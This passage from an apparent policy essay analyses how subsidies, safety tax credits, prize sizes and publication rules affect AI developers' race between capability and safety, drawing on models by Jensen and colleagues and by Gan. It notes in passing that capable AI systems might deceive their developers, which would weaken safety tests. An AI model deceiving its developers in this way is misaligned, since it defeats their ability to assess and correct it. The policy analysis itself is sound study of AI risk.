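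Existing write-offs and exemptions also resemble the middle row, so their effect on safety depends on θ. Nobody has measured θ for the most capable AI models. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that safety improves steadily with compute on some tests, but those tests are weak evidence about systems that might deceive their developers. The model also leaves out timing, so it can't show whether a subsidy makes the danger arrive sooner and gives society less time to prepare.

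### Subsidising only one developer

A government could subsidise one company instead of the whole industry. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer brings the chance of a safe outcome as close to 100% as the government likes. The developer's rivals can no longer compete, so it can spend its cheap compute on safety. A smaller subsidy can make a safe outcome less likely, because it gives the developer more compute without freeing it from competition.

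The result depends on the prize being fixed. A developer that also valued performance for its own sake might keep improving it even without rivals. The government would also create a monopoly in a very powerful technology, a danger the model leaves out.

Subsidising the more cautious company can also be a mistake. Jensen and colleagues find that if only the winner can cause a disaster, the subsidy should go to the company that considers safety harder to achieve, provided that the two disagree strongly about this. If they disagree less, subsidising the other company can be better. If the cautious company instead differs in expecting a disaster to be worse, it is often safer to subsidise its reckless rival, because the reckless company cuts corners more readily when it falls behind, while the cautious one keeps up its safety spending.

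The researchers reached these conclusions by solving the model for many sets of numbers, not by proof. The results still cast doubt on giving a preferred company a modest advantage. Tax rules already create such advantages unintentionally, because profitable developers can use their deductions and credits years before loss-making ones can.

### The prize for winning the race

Safety credits look less promising in Gan's model of racing companies, which adds time. Suppose a credit led three racing companies to raise the share of compute they use for safety from 5% to 10%. They would also raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 59%, and the risk of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 67.5%. If they instead agreed on the capability research share that was best for them as a group, using the same 10% for safety would reduce the risk to 5%.

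More productive safety research has a similar effect. If each month of it added 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall to 63% if companies kept to their original speed, but they would speed up, and the risk would be 66%. Across the larger improvements Gan tests, this speeding up cancels between a quarter and a third of the reduction in risk. The figures depend on the same guesses about danger and safety research as Gan's comparison of compute floors and risk ceilings.

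Companies speed up because each one decides how much a month of delay is worth to itself. In Gan's model, a racing company accepts another month only if it would lower the industry's total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three companies, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3 percentage points. Companies acting together would accept the month for a reduction of only 0.25 points, because delaying everyone equally doesn't change who wins.

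A safety credit changes none of the terms in this formula, but reducing the prize does. If the prize's share falls from 50% to 25%, companies cut capability research from 50% of compute to 8%, and the risk falls from 75% to 49%. If its share instead rises to 75%, they devote 95% of compute to capability research and the risk rises to 81%. A government that promised a large contract to the first company to reach some level of capability would therefore make the race more dangerous.

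An ordinary profits tax would not help, because it would shrink the prize and the companies' other value in the same proportion. The tax would have to fall on the extra profit from winning. In Gan's example, it would need to take two thirds of the prize to reduce the prize's share to 25%. A tax authority would struggle to separate the extra profit from the normal reward for a better product.

Companies could also slow the race by publishing their capability research. If they all did so immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow down as much as if they had agreed on a common pace. Haykel's credit requires developers to publish only their safety research, which helps rivals become safer but does not reduce the reward for being ahead. Extending the requirement to capability research would slow the race among domestic companies, but it would also give the results to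 foreign competitors, an effect that Gan's model of publication leaves out.
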